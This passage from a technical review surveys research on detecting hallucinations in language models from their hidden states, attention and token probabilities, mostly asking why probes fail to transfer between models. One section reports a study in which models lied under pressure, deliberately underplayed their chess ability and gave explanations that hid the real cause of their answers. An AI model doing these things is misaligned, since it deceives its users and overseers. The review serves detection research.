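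In one experiment, Simhi and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would answer wrongly despite knowing the answer, using the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. A classifier can't learn anything from a generic dataset at that point, because the dataset pairs the same question with a right and a wrong answer, and the hidden states are identical until the answers begin. Labels on the model's own answers can help because they separate questions the model goes on to answer correctly from questions it gets wrong.

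Mistral showed the same pattern. Classifiers trained on Mistral's own errors at the end of the question could predict new errors. Generic classifiers, trained at the end of the answer, did no better than chance when applied before the answer, and sometimes worse. Using labels from Mistral's own answers wasn't enough, because the classifier also has to be trained at the position where it will be used. When Simhi and colleagues trained on Mistral's own errors at the end of the answer and tested before it, accuracy reached 60% to 70% at some layers on TriviaQA and stayed low on Natural Questions.

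Anyone who wants to stop a false answer before the model starts writing it needs to know which questions that model gets wrong, and they cannot learn this from another model's answers.

### Invented and natural mistakes

The older experiments by CH-Wang and colleagues offer a check on the prediction for source-based labels. They had Llama-2-13B summarise news articles, continue conversations using a given fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked each answer for content that the source did not support, and the researchers called these natural mistakes "organic".

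They also collected invented mistakes. For the news task, they used an existing dataset in which people had edited correct summaries to make them wrong. For the other two tasks, they left the human-written answer alone and changed the source. One answer, for example, called Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century. The source had called him one of the century's most significant cultural icons, and they changed this to one of its least well-known musicians, which made the unchanged answer a hallucination.

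CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on each type of mistake and tested them on natural ones. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination) and recall (the share of hallucinated answers that the probe flags). Guessing has no fixed F1 score. For example, if 54% of answers contain a hallucination, flagging every answer gives a precision of 0.54, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.70. The last column of the table therefore gives the F1 of a random guesser whose flagging rate the researchers tuned.

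| Task | Trained on natural mistakes | Trained on invented mistakes | Random guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Conversations | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

On restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on invented mistakes was no better than random guessing. On conversations, it lost most of its advantage over guessing. The researchers used as much invented training data as natural data for both tasks, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain these results. The news probe had fewer invented examples but kept more of its advantage, possibly because the news errors were edits to the summary itself. In the other tasks, the text was true to its original source and only the source had changed.

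The reverse test gave uneven results. Probes trained on natural mistakes had an F1 of 0.90 on invented mistakes in conversations and 0.94 in restaurant descriptions, so natural mistakes were the better training data for those tasks. In news summaries, F1 was 0.17. Unless most of its alarms were false, the probe caught only about a tenth of the edited summaries. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the two news datasets had different annotation instructions. A badly placed threshold could also contribute, since F1, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold.

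Another experiment in the same study is more favourable to borrowed labels. It separates the effect of who wrote an answer from the effect of the type of mistake. CH-Wang and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B's labelled answers through Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B and trained new probes on those models' hidden states. They found no statistically significant difference in detection between the three models, even though the 7B and 70B models had written none of the answers.

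That supports the prediction that authorship matters little when the source is available, but all three models belong to one family, so they may have more in common than a typical generator and reader. Also, the probes for the 7B and 70B models were trained and tested on the same model's answers, so they were not tested on whether training on another model's mistakes helps detect the reader's own.

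The prediction also requires the training mistakes to resemble those that models really make, a condition missing from the account of re-reading. Earlier work cited by CH-Wang and colleagues had shown that errors invented for tests differ in wording from errors in generated text. Their own results suggest that the hidden states differ too. For source-based detection, another model's real answers are therefore probably better training data than correct answers with errors deliberately added.

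### Effects of the prompt and the annotator

A probe can get worse even when the same model generates and processes every answer. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied how the training data was built and kept the rest of the set-up the same. In one experiment, Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions in three ways: with the answer only, after one sentence of reasoning, or after step-by-step reasoning.

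Asking for reasoning often made mistakes harder to detect, though it did not lower the accuracy of the answers. Asking for only one sentence of reasoning was generally the worst. Srey and colleagues suspect that a single sentence adds stock phrases but little information about whether the answer is right. In one exception, on a set of mathematics problems, reasoning improved both Gemma's answers and the detection of its mistakes. Srey and colleagues recommend answer-only prompts by default but warn that the effect depends on the model and the signal.

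A follow-up test suggests why wording matters. Srey and colleagues removed sentences that did not contribute to Gemma's reasoning and had it read the shortened text. This changed the scores of several detectors more than keeping the full text and averaging over only the useful tokens, apparently because the removed sentences had altered the hidden states of the words around them. Answers borrowed from another model would contain that model's phrasing, which could shift the hidden states at a labelled name even when both models have learned the same facts. However, some scores rose and others fell, and another language model had chosen which sentences to remove.

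The labelling method made a clearer difference. Srey and colleagues compared three automatic annotators on short answers: ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference answer; AlignScore, a model that scores factual consistency; and the language model Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. On science questions, labels from one version of ROUGE matched a human annotator's on 55% of answers, while Gemini's matched on 94%. Probes trained on Gemini's labels consistently had the highest AUC.

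If word overlap is the only affordable way to label a new model's answers, a probe trained on a few careful labels of another model's answers might work better than one trained on many word-overlap labels of the new model's own answers. Srey and colleagues did not test this, but the difference between 55% and 94% agreement makes it plausible.

A change of subject can also hurt a detector more than a change of model. A probe trained on 256 labelled claims from Qwen-3-8B's own short biographies had an AUC of 0.78 on other claims from that set, but averaged 0.62 on eight other sets also written by Qwen. A detector for Mistral lost far less performance when it was trained on Llama's answers. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that borrowed labels on the same subject can be more useful than labels on a model's own answers about a different subject.

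Srey and colleagues also had models read claims that other models had generated, using probes trained on the reader's own answers to benchmark questions. These detectors were sometimes as good as those using the generator's signals, and occasionally better, depending on the reader and the signal. Training on the reader's own answers is the opposite of training on borrowed labels, so the result supports re-reading more than label reuse.

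### Own outputs and new kinds of mistake

If borrowed text teaches a detector the wrong features, training it on the model's own outputs might also make it work in new situations. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea for lies in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. A lie differs from a hallucination because the model must know that what it states is false, so a wrong guess at a bridge designer's name isn't a lie.

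The labels still resemble those of WACK. Hopkins and colleagues asked a question neutrally to establish what a model believed, then asked it again under pressure, for instance while the model played a company's press officer. If the answers conflicted, they treated the second as a possible lie and had GPT-5, which was given the facts, review the case. The full collection covered 12 settings and about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

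They then trained Gemma-3 models with LoRA adapters to answer whether they had lied, using half of the lie types. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking the untrained model. Neither more training nor more varied training data closed the gap.

Transfer depended on how similar the situations looked. Training on cases where a model denied it could handle ASCII text helped detect deliberately weak chess play, where the model also understated its ability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. By comparison, the classifiers of Simhi and colleagues transferred between settings with little loss in performance, perhaps because they all involved short answers to quiz questions.

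Some of the lies may also have left no signal for a detector to find. In one setting, a star marked a wrong answer. The model chose that answer, then gave a plausible reason that did not mention the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the model may have had no access to the real cause of its choice when it wrote the explanation. If so, a correct label on the model's own output records a fact that its later hidden states do not contain.

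The study is limited evidence about hallucination probes. The detectors answered yes or no in words instead of classifying hidden states directly, and the GPT-5 review changed about a quarter of the labels, so the line between lying and confusion was often unclear. Hopkins and colleagues also report no matching detector trained only on borrowed lies, so although own-output labels did not produce a general lie detector, borrowed ones might have done worse.

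## Tests that move a trained probe unchanged to another model

If a probe trained on model A worked unchanged on model B, it could score B's answers with no further labels or training. In three 2026 studies, detectors moved this way did about as well as guessing.

### Three models with hidden states of equal length

Deng and colleagues began with a small pilot on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B. These models' hidden states have the same length, so a probe trained on one can run on another without conversion. The researchers took up to 1,000 examples from each of seven benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, conversation, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. For each model, they trained a probe on 20% of the examples (at most 1,400) and tested on the rest.

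One study trained three detectors for each of three models. MM averages the hidden states of true answers and of false answers, then scores new answers by their position along the line between the two averages. SEP is a linear probe designed to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, without sampling others. SAPLMA is a small neural network. Each detector ranked its own model's answers well but performed close to chance on the other two models' answers. The training and test answers came from the same benchmarks, so a change of subject cannot explain the drop.

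The main experiment covers eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Deng and colleagues trained each detector on two families and tested it on the third. The models' hidden states differ in length, so they lengthened the shorter vectors by inserting zeros among the numbers. For example, (a, b, c) becomes (a, 0, b, 0, c, 0). This makes the lengths equal but does not make each position mean the same thing in every model. The three detectors from the pilot, and a fourth called LapEigvals that uses attention patterns, had average AUCs between 0.498 and 0.518.

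Deng and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the model and switching the subject. When they trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, ordinary trained detectors averaged 0.64 to 0.68. Evidently, such detectors can learn something general about wrong answers when all the hidden states come from one model. Because the two experiments used different training data, Deng and colleagues treat the contrast as support for a mismatch between hidden states, not proof.

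### Hidden states, attention and activation maps

In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with labels for whether a source supports the text. They used six models from the Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 generations, training on five and testing on the sixth. The labelled answers for three models came from RAGTruth, and Qwen2.5-32B labelled the answers of the other three. For the hidden-state probe, they took vectors from layer 24, padded them to 5,120 numbers, reduced them to the 128 directions along which the training data vary most, and fitted a linear classifier.

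They also tested Lookback Lens, a detector based on attention. An attention head is a part of a layer that decides how much each token draws on each earlier token. For every head, Lookback Lens computes the ratio

ρ = a_prompt / (a_prompt + a_answer)

where a_prompt is the average attention to a token of the prompt and a_answer the average attention to a token of the answer so far. A low ratio means that the model is drawing mainly on its own words, which can be a sign that it has left the source behind. A linear classifier then combines the ratios of all the heads.

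*ACTMAP* (Dardini and Calegari, 2026) tests a detector with much richer input. The detector records the hidden state of every layer at every token of an answer and condenses these into a table that has the same shape for every model. It uses twelve statistics to summarise how each hidden-state value changes over the answer, such as its average in the first quarter and its trend. It also averages neighbouring layers into 32 rows and neighbouring positions in the hidden-state vector into 128 columns. A small neural network then reads the table. Dardini and Calegari trained this network on two of three models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and tested it on the third, using four sets of questions and summaries.

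| Detector | Training data | AUC on the unseen model | Best training-free detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four detectors, Deng and colleagues | Two families | 0.498–0.518 | 0.715 |
| Hidden-state probe, Bar-Shalom and colleagues | Five models | 0.514 | 0.598 |
| Lookback Lens, Bar-Shalom and colleagues | Five models | 0.515 | 0.598 |
| ActMap, Dardini and Calegari | Two models | 0.510 | 0.741 |

In all three studies, a detector that needs no labels clearly beat the moved probes. In the first row, the best such detector has a model reconstruct the question from the answer. In the other rows, the winning detectors use the probabilities of the generated tokens.

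Training on more models did not help the ordinary detectors. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained on one model and tested on the other five, the hidden-state probe scored 0.516 and Lookback Lens scored 0.514, almost the same as after training on five models.

Transfer between similar models worked no better. Dardini and Calegari moved ActMap from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B, which shares its family and tokenizer, and the AUC was 0.520, compared with 0.517 in the other direction. A detector trained on Qwen3-32B's own answers reached 0.868 on the same kinds of question, so the larger model's hidden states were not the cause of the low score.

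The Bologna result is the most convincing of the three in one respect, because Dardini and Calegari were reporting a failure of their own method, ActMap. They conclude that the boundary it learns between correct and incorrect answers does not line up across generators. Deng and colleagues and Bar-Shalom and colleagues used the ordinary probes as baselines for new detectors of their own, so they had little reason to improve the probes. Bar-Shalom and colleagues, for example, took layer 24 from every model, which is 60% of the way through Llama-2-13B and 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B.

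A moved detector's output also doesn't show that the detector has stopped working. On unseen models, ActMap's predicted probability of a correct answer was off by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.06 on the model it was trained on. Half of the test answers were correct, so a detector that cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones should output 0.5 every time. An error of 0.34 means that ActMap's typical outputs were nearer 0.16 or 0.84, although they had almost no relation to whether the answers were correct.

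### How a good probe can score 0.50

Suppose again that hidden states have only two numbers. In model A, correct items scatter around (−1, 0) and hallucinated items around (1, 0), with a variance of 1 in each direction. The best linear probe has weights w_A = (1, 0), so it reads the first number and ignores the second. The difference between the scores of a random hallucinated item and a random correct one has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, which gives

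AUC = Φ(2/√2) = 0.92

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Model B stores the same information rotated by 90 degrees. Its hidden states scatter around (0, −1) for correct items and (0, 1) for hallucinated ones. A's probe still uses the first number, which averages 0 for both groups, so its AUC is 0.50. A probe refitted on B's hidden states has weights (0, 1) and an AUC of 0.92.

If B's hidden states are rotated by another angle θ, the AUC of A's probe is Φ(√2·cos θ). The AUC is 0.76 at 60 degrees and 0.08 at 180 degrees, where the probe ranks the items in reverse.

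In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/64 or −1/64, and the formula then gives an AUC of 0.51 or 0.49.

Actual scores vary more than this because hidden states do not spread equally in all directions. In Bar-Shalom and colleagues' test, the hidden-state probe scored from 0.43 to 0.61 on individual models and tasks. Scores varied even more when the researchers used the same kind of probe to predict whether a harmful request would get past a model's safety training. The probe scored 0.73 on Llama-2-7B and 0.26 on Llama-2-13B. Reversing its sign on Llama-2-13B would have raised the score to 0.74, but nobody could know to do that without labels from that model.

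There is little reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same axes for their hidden states, because a later layer can undo a rotation. If a matrix R rotates the hidden state h, and the next weight matrix W is replaced by W R⁻¹, the result is the same, since (W R⁻¹)(R h) = W h. A fine-tuned copy of a model starts from the original's weights and should keep most of its axes, so a probe trained on the original might still work on the copy. The table includes no transfers between a model and its fine-tuned copy.

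A control experiment within a single model fits this account. Dardini and Calegari shuffled the positions in Qwen3-8B's hidden states before averaging neighbouring ones into columns. The shuffling kept every value and changed only which values were averaged together, yet the AUC on trivia questions fell from 0.886 to 0.713.

### Attention heads in different places

Lookback Lens has the same problem, even though it does not use hidden states directly. Suppose models A and B each have two attention heads. In A, head 1's lookback ratio is 0.7 at correct tokens and 0.2 at hallucinated ones, while head 2's ratio is always 0.5. B has the same heads in the opposite order. A classifier trained on A that uses only head 1 would receive 0.5 at every token in B, so its AUC would be 0.50. Swapping the order of B's heads would fully restore its performance.

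The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary because the layer adds up their contributions. Bar-Shalom and colleagues show that reordering the heads in a standard attention layer, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged. The order of layers does matter, because each layer works on the output of the previous one. But the 20th layer doesn't necessarily do the same job in a model with 28 layers as in one with 40.

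Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, to see how far real heads disagree. Both models had described a restaurant in Santa Barbara from a list of facts. The list showed that the restaurant was closed on Mondays and that its hours varied by day, but both models wrote that it opened from Monday to Sunday with the same hours every day. The researchers compared the lookback ratios of the 1,024 heads at the false word "Sunday", matching heads by layer and head number, and found a correlation of 0.04. At layer 30, head 13, the ratio was close to its maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral.

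They repeated this for all 104 words that both models had hallucinated in answer to the same request and that both tokenizers treat as one token. The correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19. Some of the disagreement may arise because each model processed its own answer, so the shared word appeared in different sentences. A cleaner comparison would have both models process the same answer. Even so, differences in wording alone seem unlikely to bring the correlation so close to zero.

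### What the failures leave open about labels

In the pilot by Deng and colleagues, B's own probe did well on B's answers while A's probe failed on them, as in the rotation example. A score near 0.50 after weight transfer is therefore evidence that the models use different coordinates, but not that A's labels are useless to B, because nobody used those labels to fit a probe on B.

For the same reason, these failures do not contradict the small losses in Obeso and colleagues' matrix, where every probe read activations from the model it was trained on.

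Weight transfer changes both the text and the hidden states, while the matrix changed only the text. If ordinary probes react to a change of text much as those LoRA probes did, then nearly all of the fall to 0.50 comes from the change in hidden states. This evidence is weaker than a single experiment that separated the two changes, because it compares studies that used different probes and labels.

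To find out why a probe trained on model A fails on model B, researchers could test three probes on B's own answers. The first is A's probe, unchanged. The second is trained on B's hidden states as B reads A's labelled answers. The third is trained on B's own answers, with new labels. If the probes scored 0.50, 0.88 and 0.90 respectively, the different coordinates of the two models' hidden states would explain the failure, and A's labels would be almost as good as new ones. If they scored 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, training on A's answers instead of B's would also be a serious problem.

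The second probe does not appear in the tests by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, in the pilot or leave-one-family-out results of Deng and colleagues, or in ActMap's transfer tests. In all of these, each model's internal signals come from answers it wrote itself. Dardini and Calegari conclude that a new deployment needs labels from its own setting. Their results justify this for a detector moved without retraining, but do not show whether ActMap could learn from old answers that the new model has re-read.

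### Converting a probe with unlabelled text

If the coordinates are the obstacle, converting them might remove it. Suppose that, whenever the two models read the same text,

h_B ≈ R h_A + c

where R is a matrix that can be inverted and c is a fixed shift. Then h_A ≈ R⁻¹(h_B − c), and substituting this into A's probe gives a probe for B:

w_B = (R⁻¹)ᵀ w_A and b_B = b_A − w_B·c

In the two-dimensional example, R rotates vectors by 90 degrees and c is zero. The formula changes the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which raises the AUC on B from 0.50 to 0.92 without using any labels from B. If the shift c were not zero, leaving it out would not change the ranking, but A's alarm threshold would no longer suit B.

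Estimating the conversion requires running both models on the same text, which needs no labels. Fitting the map from model B's hidden states to model A's, h_A ≈ S h_B + d, is easier than the reverse because it requires no inversion and works when the vectors differ in length. The converted probe then has weights w_B = Sᵀ w_A and constant b_B = b_A + w_A·d. For two models with vectors of 4,096 numbers, S contains 16.8 million entries. Each shared token supplies 4,096 equations, so the fit needs more than 4,096 tokens and in practice many times that, which is still a small amount of text. If the tokenizers differ, one can pair the hidden states at the ends of words.

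When S is fitted by ordinary least squares, B's probe can instead be fitted directly to the scores that A's probe gives the shared text. This produces exactly the same probe as fitting S and then applying A's weights, but requires estimating 4,097 numbers instead of millions. The conversion therefore amounts to training B's probe on labels from A's probe, including the wrong ones. One can check the fit without human labels by comparing the two probes' scores on further text.

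Even if the two probes agree, the converted one may miss B's own guesses, as a probe trained on borrowed labels can. If A's labelled answers are still available, researchers can run them through B and train a probe directly on the original labels. Conversion is most useful when the probe is available but the labelled text is not, for instance because the text contained private data.

Only experiments can show whether real hidden states fit the equation well enough. Bar-Shalom and colleagues cite earlier findings that different networks encode similar meanings and that linear transformations can relate their hidden states. Some of that work uses model stitching, in which researchers run the early layers of one network, pass the result through a simple trained layer, and feed the output into the later layers of another network. If the joined network still performs well, the simple layer must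 have passed on most of the information the later layers need.

Relative representations avoid fitting a map. They describe each text by how similar its hidden state is to those of a fixed set of anchor texts, which both models read. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which stays the same when a rotation R is applied to both: cos(R h, R a) = cos(h, a). A probe trained on A's similarities could therefore run on B's. The original probe learned from raw hidden states, so this requires training a new one on A's labelled data. Adding the same vector to all of a model's hidden states also changes the cosines, unless one first subtracts each model's average hidden state.

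This evidence concerns hidden states in general. Bar-Shalom and colleagues cite it as motivation but do not try a fitted linear map on their hallucination labels. The direction that separates true from false text may account for only a small part of the variation in hidden states, so a map could reproduce nearly everything else and still lose that direction.

A measurement by Deng and colleagues suggests that a rotation alone is too simple to describe how models' hidden states differ. They took the answers to 5,000 questions and found each answer's ten nearest neighbors in one model's hidden states. They then checked how many of the matching answers were also among the ten nearest in another model's. Across five pairs of models, the overlap was 3% to 11%, far above the 0.2% expected by chance. A pure rotation would give 100% if both models read the same text. Here each model read its own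 answers, which lowers the overlap, and a shift or an uneven stretch would lower it too, so a general linear map remains possible.

### Matching heads from a single answer

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested a way to match attention heads between models. They first paired layers by relative depth, so that the middle layer of one model goes with the middle layer of the other. Within each pair, they computed every head's average lookback ratio and matched the heads to minimize the total difference between these averages. For the new model, the averages came from the one unlabelled answer being checked. They then applied the Lookback Lens classifier to the reordered heads.

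The mean AUC on unseen models rose from 0.515 to 0.571. This supports the idea that misplaced heads cause part of the failure, but token probabilities still did better, at 0.598. AUC rose from 0.488 to 0.613 on Llama-2-7B but fell from 0.543 to 0.501 on Qwen2.5-3B.

Several features of the procedure limited its performance. An average describes a head poorly. A head that stays at 0.45 has the same average as one that alternates between 0.7 and 0.2, though only the second reacts to anything. The method also fits every model to the training model with the fewest heads. In five of the six tests that was Qwen2.5-3B, which has 16 heads per layer, so the method discarded 24 of the 40 heads in each matched layer of Llama-2-13B.

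Bar-Shalom and colleagues aligned each answer separately so that the method would not need a collection of answers from the new model. But someone deploying a model can usually gather thousands of unlabelled texts, run both models on them, and match the heads whose values rise and fall together from token to token. That would use far more information than a single average per head, so 0.571 may not be the limit of what alignment can recover.

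## Detectors built on signals that can be compared across models

Matching heads partly fixed Lookback Lens's failure, but it required guessing which head in one model corresponds to which head in another. Some newer detectors avoid this guess by using quantities that every model produces in the same form, or by processing a model's signals in a way that ignores their order. LOS-Net and GURI use output probabilities, LEMON uses attention, and ACT-ViT and CHORD use hidden states.

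### Output probabilities

Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. Vocabularies differ in size and order, so the thousandth probability in one model doesn't correspond to the thousandth in another. LOS-Net avoids this problem by sorting the probabilities. For each token of an answer, it keeps the highest ones (ten in the tests below) in descending order, along with the probability of the token the model wrote. Any model's answer becomes a table with one row per token and the same eleven columns. A small Transformer, the kind of network that language models also use, uses this table to estimate whether the answer is correct.

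LOS-Net sorts the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, which discards the words themselves. Suppose a model is writing a sentence about the Orvell Bridge. For the verb, it gives "opened" a probability of 0.50 and "was" 0.45, and either word could begin a true statement. For the year, it gives "1931" 0.50 and "1913" 0.45, and only one of those is right. LOS-Net receives the same two numbers in both cases, although only the second case suggests a possible hallucination.

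GURI, the gray-box detector in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, puts the words back in a form that all models share. It turns each candidate token into text and splits the text with one fixed tokenizer, taken from the model Phi-4-mini. Every piece in that tokenizer's vocabulary has a code of 3,072 random numbers, which the researchers drew once and never changed. For a candidate s with pieces v_1 to v_m, GURI averages the pieces' codes and scales the result to length 1:

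e(s) = c / ‖c‖, where c = (C(v_1) + … + C(v_m)) / m

A small network then combines this code with the candidate's probability into a single number, which replaces the plain probability in LOS-Net's table. The rest of the detector is the same as LOS-Net. The token "Lind" gets the same code whether it comes from Gemma or Llama, even though the two models number their tokens differently.

The researchers trained each detector on one of three models (Gemma-4-12B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3-8B) and tested it unchanged on the other two. With three question sets, this gives 18 transfers. The models answered the HotpotQA and TriviaQA questions from memory and received a source passage for each NQ-WC question. The table gives average AUCs on the target models.

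| Question set | Target's own confidence | LOS-Net, moved | GURI, moved | GURI trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| NQ-WC | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Over all 18 transfers, GURI averages 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the target model's confidence score and 0.80 for a GURI trained on the target's own labels. Labels from another model therefore give a little under half the improvement over the confidence score that the target's own labels give. In five transfers, four of them on NQ-WC, the transferred GURI scored higher than a LOS-Net trained on the target.

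GURI beat both the transferred LOS-Net and the target model's confidence in 17 of the 18 transfers. The exception was the transfer from Ministral to Llama on HotpotQA, where GURI scored 0.50, compared with 0.69 in the reverse direction. The researchers confirmed that the detector had received the right codes but found no cause for the failure. Someone deploying GURI on a new model could not notice such a failure without labelled answers.

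LOS-Net's results suggest that a shared format does not make signals comparable across models. Its inputs have the same format for every model, yet when the detector was moved to another model, it outperformed that model's confidence in only 7 of 18 cases. Models can differ in how strongly they favour their first choice, and a detector fitted to one model's pattern will misjudge outputs from a model with a different pattern.

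The confidence score is a fairly weak baseline. It is the best of six simple statistics, such as the average or lowest token probability in the answer. The researchers used labelled answers from the target model to choose among the six, which gave the baseline a small advantage that GURI did not have. But they did not test methods that sample several answers and measure how much they disagree. Deng and colleagues found that semantic entropy, the best-known of these methods, averaged 0.70 on unseen models, compared with 0.65 for a plain probability score. If semantic entropy beat the confidence score by a similar margin here, GURI's lead would shrink by about half.

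### What the token codes contribute

Since GURI and LOS-Net differ only in the codes, the codes must account for the improvement of about 0.12 in transfer. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* also shows which codes matter, though only for detectors tested on the model they were trained on. A version given the identities of the rejected alternatives, but not of the token the model wrote, did at least as well as the full detector for all three models and question sets. A version given only the identity of the written token had an AUC 0.005 to 0.03 lower than the full detector's.

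When the researchers replaced the random codes with Phi-4-mini's trained embeddings, in which similar words have similar vectors, the AUC fell slightly in all nine cases. The embeddings also differed from the random codes in scale, so the test does not isolate the effect of meaning. Still, GURI evidently works without codes that mark "1931" and "1913" as similar. Random codes for different words are nearly perpendicular, so the detector presumably learns which particular alternatives tend to appear alongside mistakes.

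If so, what it learned should be tied to the questions it was trained on, and the results fit that. When the researchers moved GURI between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, it averaged 0.73 with the same model and 0.62 with a different one, the latter level with the confidence score. For moves between NQ-WC and either of the others, it fell to 0.53 with the same model and 0.51 with a different one, compared with 0.59 for confidence. Those moves also added or removed the source passage, so the change of subject may not be the only cause of the drop. GURI's advantage depends on having old labels for questions much like those the new model will answer.

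The researchers made each open model write exactly 100 tokens, even after it had marked the end of its answer, and both the detectors and the labelling program used the surplus text. GURI, unlike LOS-Net, can recognise an end marker among the candidates, so part of its lead may come from detecting where the real answer stops. The labels are also rough, because an answer counted as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the 100 tokens, even inside an unrelated word.

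### Attention without head numbers

LEMON needs access to a model's attention weights. Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed it so that reordering the heads within a layer cannot change LEMON's output, which means the heads don't have to be matched across models.

For every pair of tokens, a model with L layers and H heads per layer produces L × H attention weights. LEMON first reduces this data by dropping weights below 0.1, merging the whole prompt into a single unit and averaging the answer's tokens in groups of eight. It then treats the groups as points in a graph, connected by the attention between them. Each point includes the average probability that the model gave to the tokens in its group.

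Next, LEMON runs one small network, with the same weights, in every cell of the grid. The network combines a group's values with those of the earlier groups that group attended to. A second shared network follows each cell through the answer in order. LEMON then averages the results over all cells and turns the average into a score. The average does not depend on the order of the results, and it can be computed for 9 heads as well as for 40.

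The two-headed models from the discussion of Lookback Lens show why this works. In each model, one head's lookback ratio falls from 0.7 at correct tokens to 0.2 at hallucinated ones, while the other's stays at 0.5. The heads are in opposite orders in models A and B. Suppose the shared network returns 1 for any ratio below 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Its average output over the two heads is then 0 at correct tokens and 0.5 at hallucinated ones in either model, so the AUC is 1.0 for both.

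The example also shows that the alarm threshold remains tied to the model. If B had a third head whose ratio was always 0.2, its averages would become 1/3 at correct tokens and 2/3 at hallucinated ones. The ranking would still be perfect, but a threshold of 0.3, which suited A, would flag every token that B generates.

The argument is exact for heads but not for layers, because the order of layers matters. Bar-Shalom and colleagues call their treatment of layers a modelling assumption. They tested a version that mixes information across heads and layers and a simpler one that keeps every cell separate until the final average. On held-out models, the simpler version averaged 0.694 and the mixing version 0.678. The mixing version was slightly better at predicting which harmful requests would succeed.

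### LEMON on unseen models

In the main test, where ordinary probes scored about 0.51, detectors are trained on five models and tested on the sixth. The figures below are for the simpler version and are averaged over three tasks: summaries, answers based on passages, and descriptions of businesses.

| Model left out | Source of its labels | Token probability | LEMON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | People | 0.578 | 0.749 |
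| Llama-2-13B | People | 0.523 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | People | 0.676 | 0.685 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.583 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.616 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.611 | 0.663 |
| Average | | 0.598 | 0.694 |

Most of the gain is in question answering, where LEMON leads token probability by 0.18. The lead is 0.05 on summaries and 0.06 on business descriptions. Token probability does better only on Mistral-7B's summaries and business descriptions.

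LEMON's average lead is 0.14 on the three models with human labels and 0.05 on the other three. Bad labels may explain some of the difference, because they limit the score any detector can reach. Bar-Shalom and colleagues checked 90 answers that Qwen2.5-32B had labelled and found that it often flagged supported statements. For example, it marked "located in Santa Barbara, CA" as unsupported in the description of a pizza restaurant, although the record listed the city.

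Each model left out came from the same family as at least one of the five used for training, which may have made the test easier. In a second experiment, the researchers ran the six trained detectors, unchanged, on answers from ten other models, most of them from families not used in training, such as Pythia, SmolLM2 and Phi-4-mini. These models answered general questions from memory, so the labels recorded whether answers were factually correct, whereas LEMON had been trained on labels for whether a source supported the answer. LEMON's average AUC was 0.677, against 0.538 for token probability.

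That lead is larger than in the first test mainly because the baseline did worse; LEMON's score also fell slightly. For one version of Pythia, token probability scored 0.36, so it ranked answers worse than chance. Each of the ten test sets held 100 answers or fewer, so the individual results are uncertain, but LEMON won on nine of them. It lost on Phi-4-mini, 0.55 to 0.60.

Training on several models seems helpful but not essential. LEMON averaged 0.673 on the other five models when trained only on Mistral-7B's answers, and 0.643 when trained only on Llama-2-7B's.

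### What carries LEMON's transfer

Bar-Shalom and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time, and the results support the design. When they replaced the order-blind networks with ordinary ones that can distinguish cells, the average on held-out models fell to 0.587, below that of raw token probability. Removing the network that follows each cell through the answer lowered the average by only 0.005.

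Token probabilities also contribute to LEMON's performance. A network trained only on the sequence of token probabilities reached 0.645. LEMON reached 0.656 with attention but no probabilities, and 0.694 with both. So a detector can achieve nearly half of LEMON's gain over the raw probability score without using attention weights, by learning from old labels how probabilities behave around a mistake. This may also help explain how LEMON could succeed on questions without a source, where there is no passage for the model to attend to.

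Itkin's text-based detector, which uses small outside models, averaged 0.808 on unseen generators in RAGTruth, the dataset that also supplied LEMON's human labels. LEMON averaged 0.730 on its three human-labelled models. The scores are only roughly comparable because the generators differed and Itkin's detector scored single words, while LEMON scores groups of eight tokens. Still, when the source documents are available, it is doubtful that a new model's attention weights are worth collecting for accuracy alone.

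LEMON's stronger claim is speed. It scores an answer while the model is generating it, and in a timing test on Llama-2-13B the simpler version added 6% to the time per token. Most of the added time went to extracting the attention weights and updating the graph, and about a ninth went to running the detector. Extraction takes time because exposing the weights requires a slower method of computing attention.

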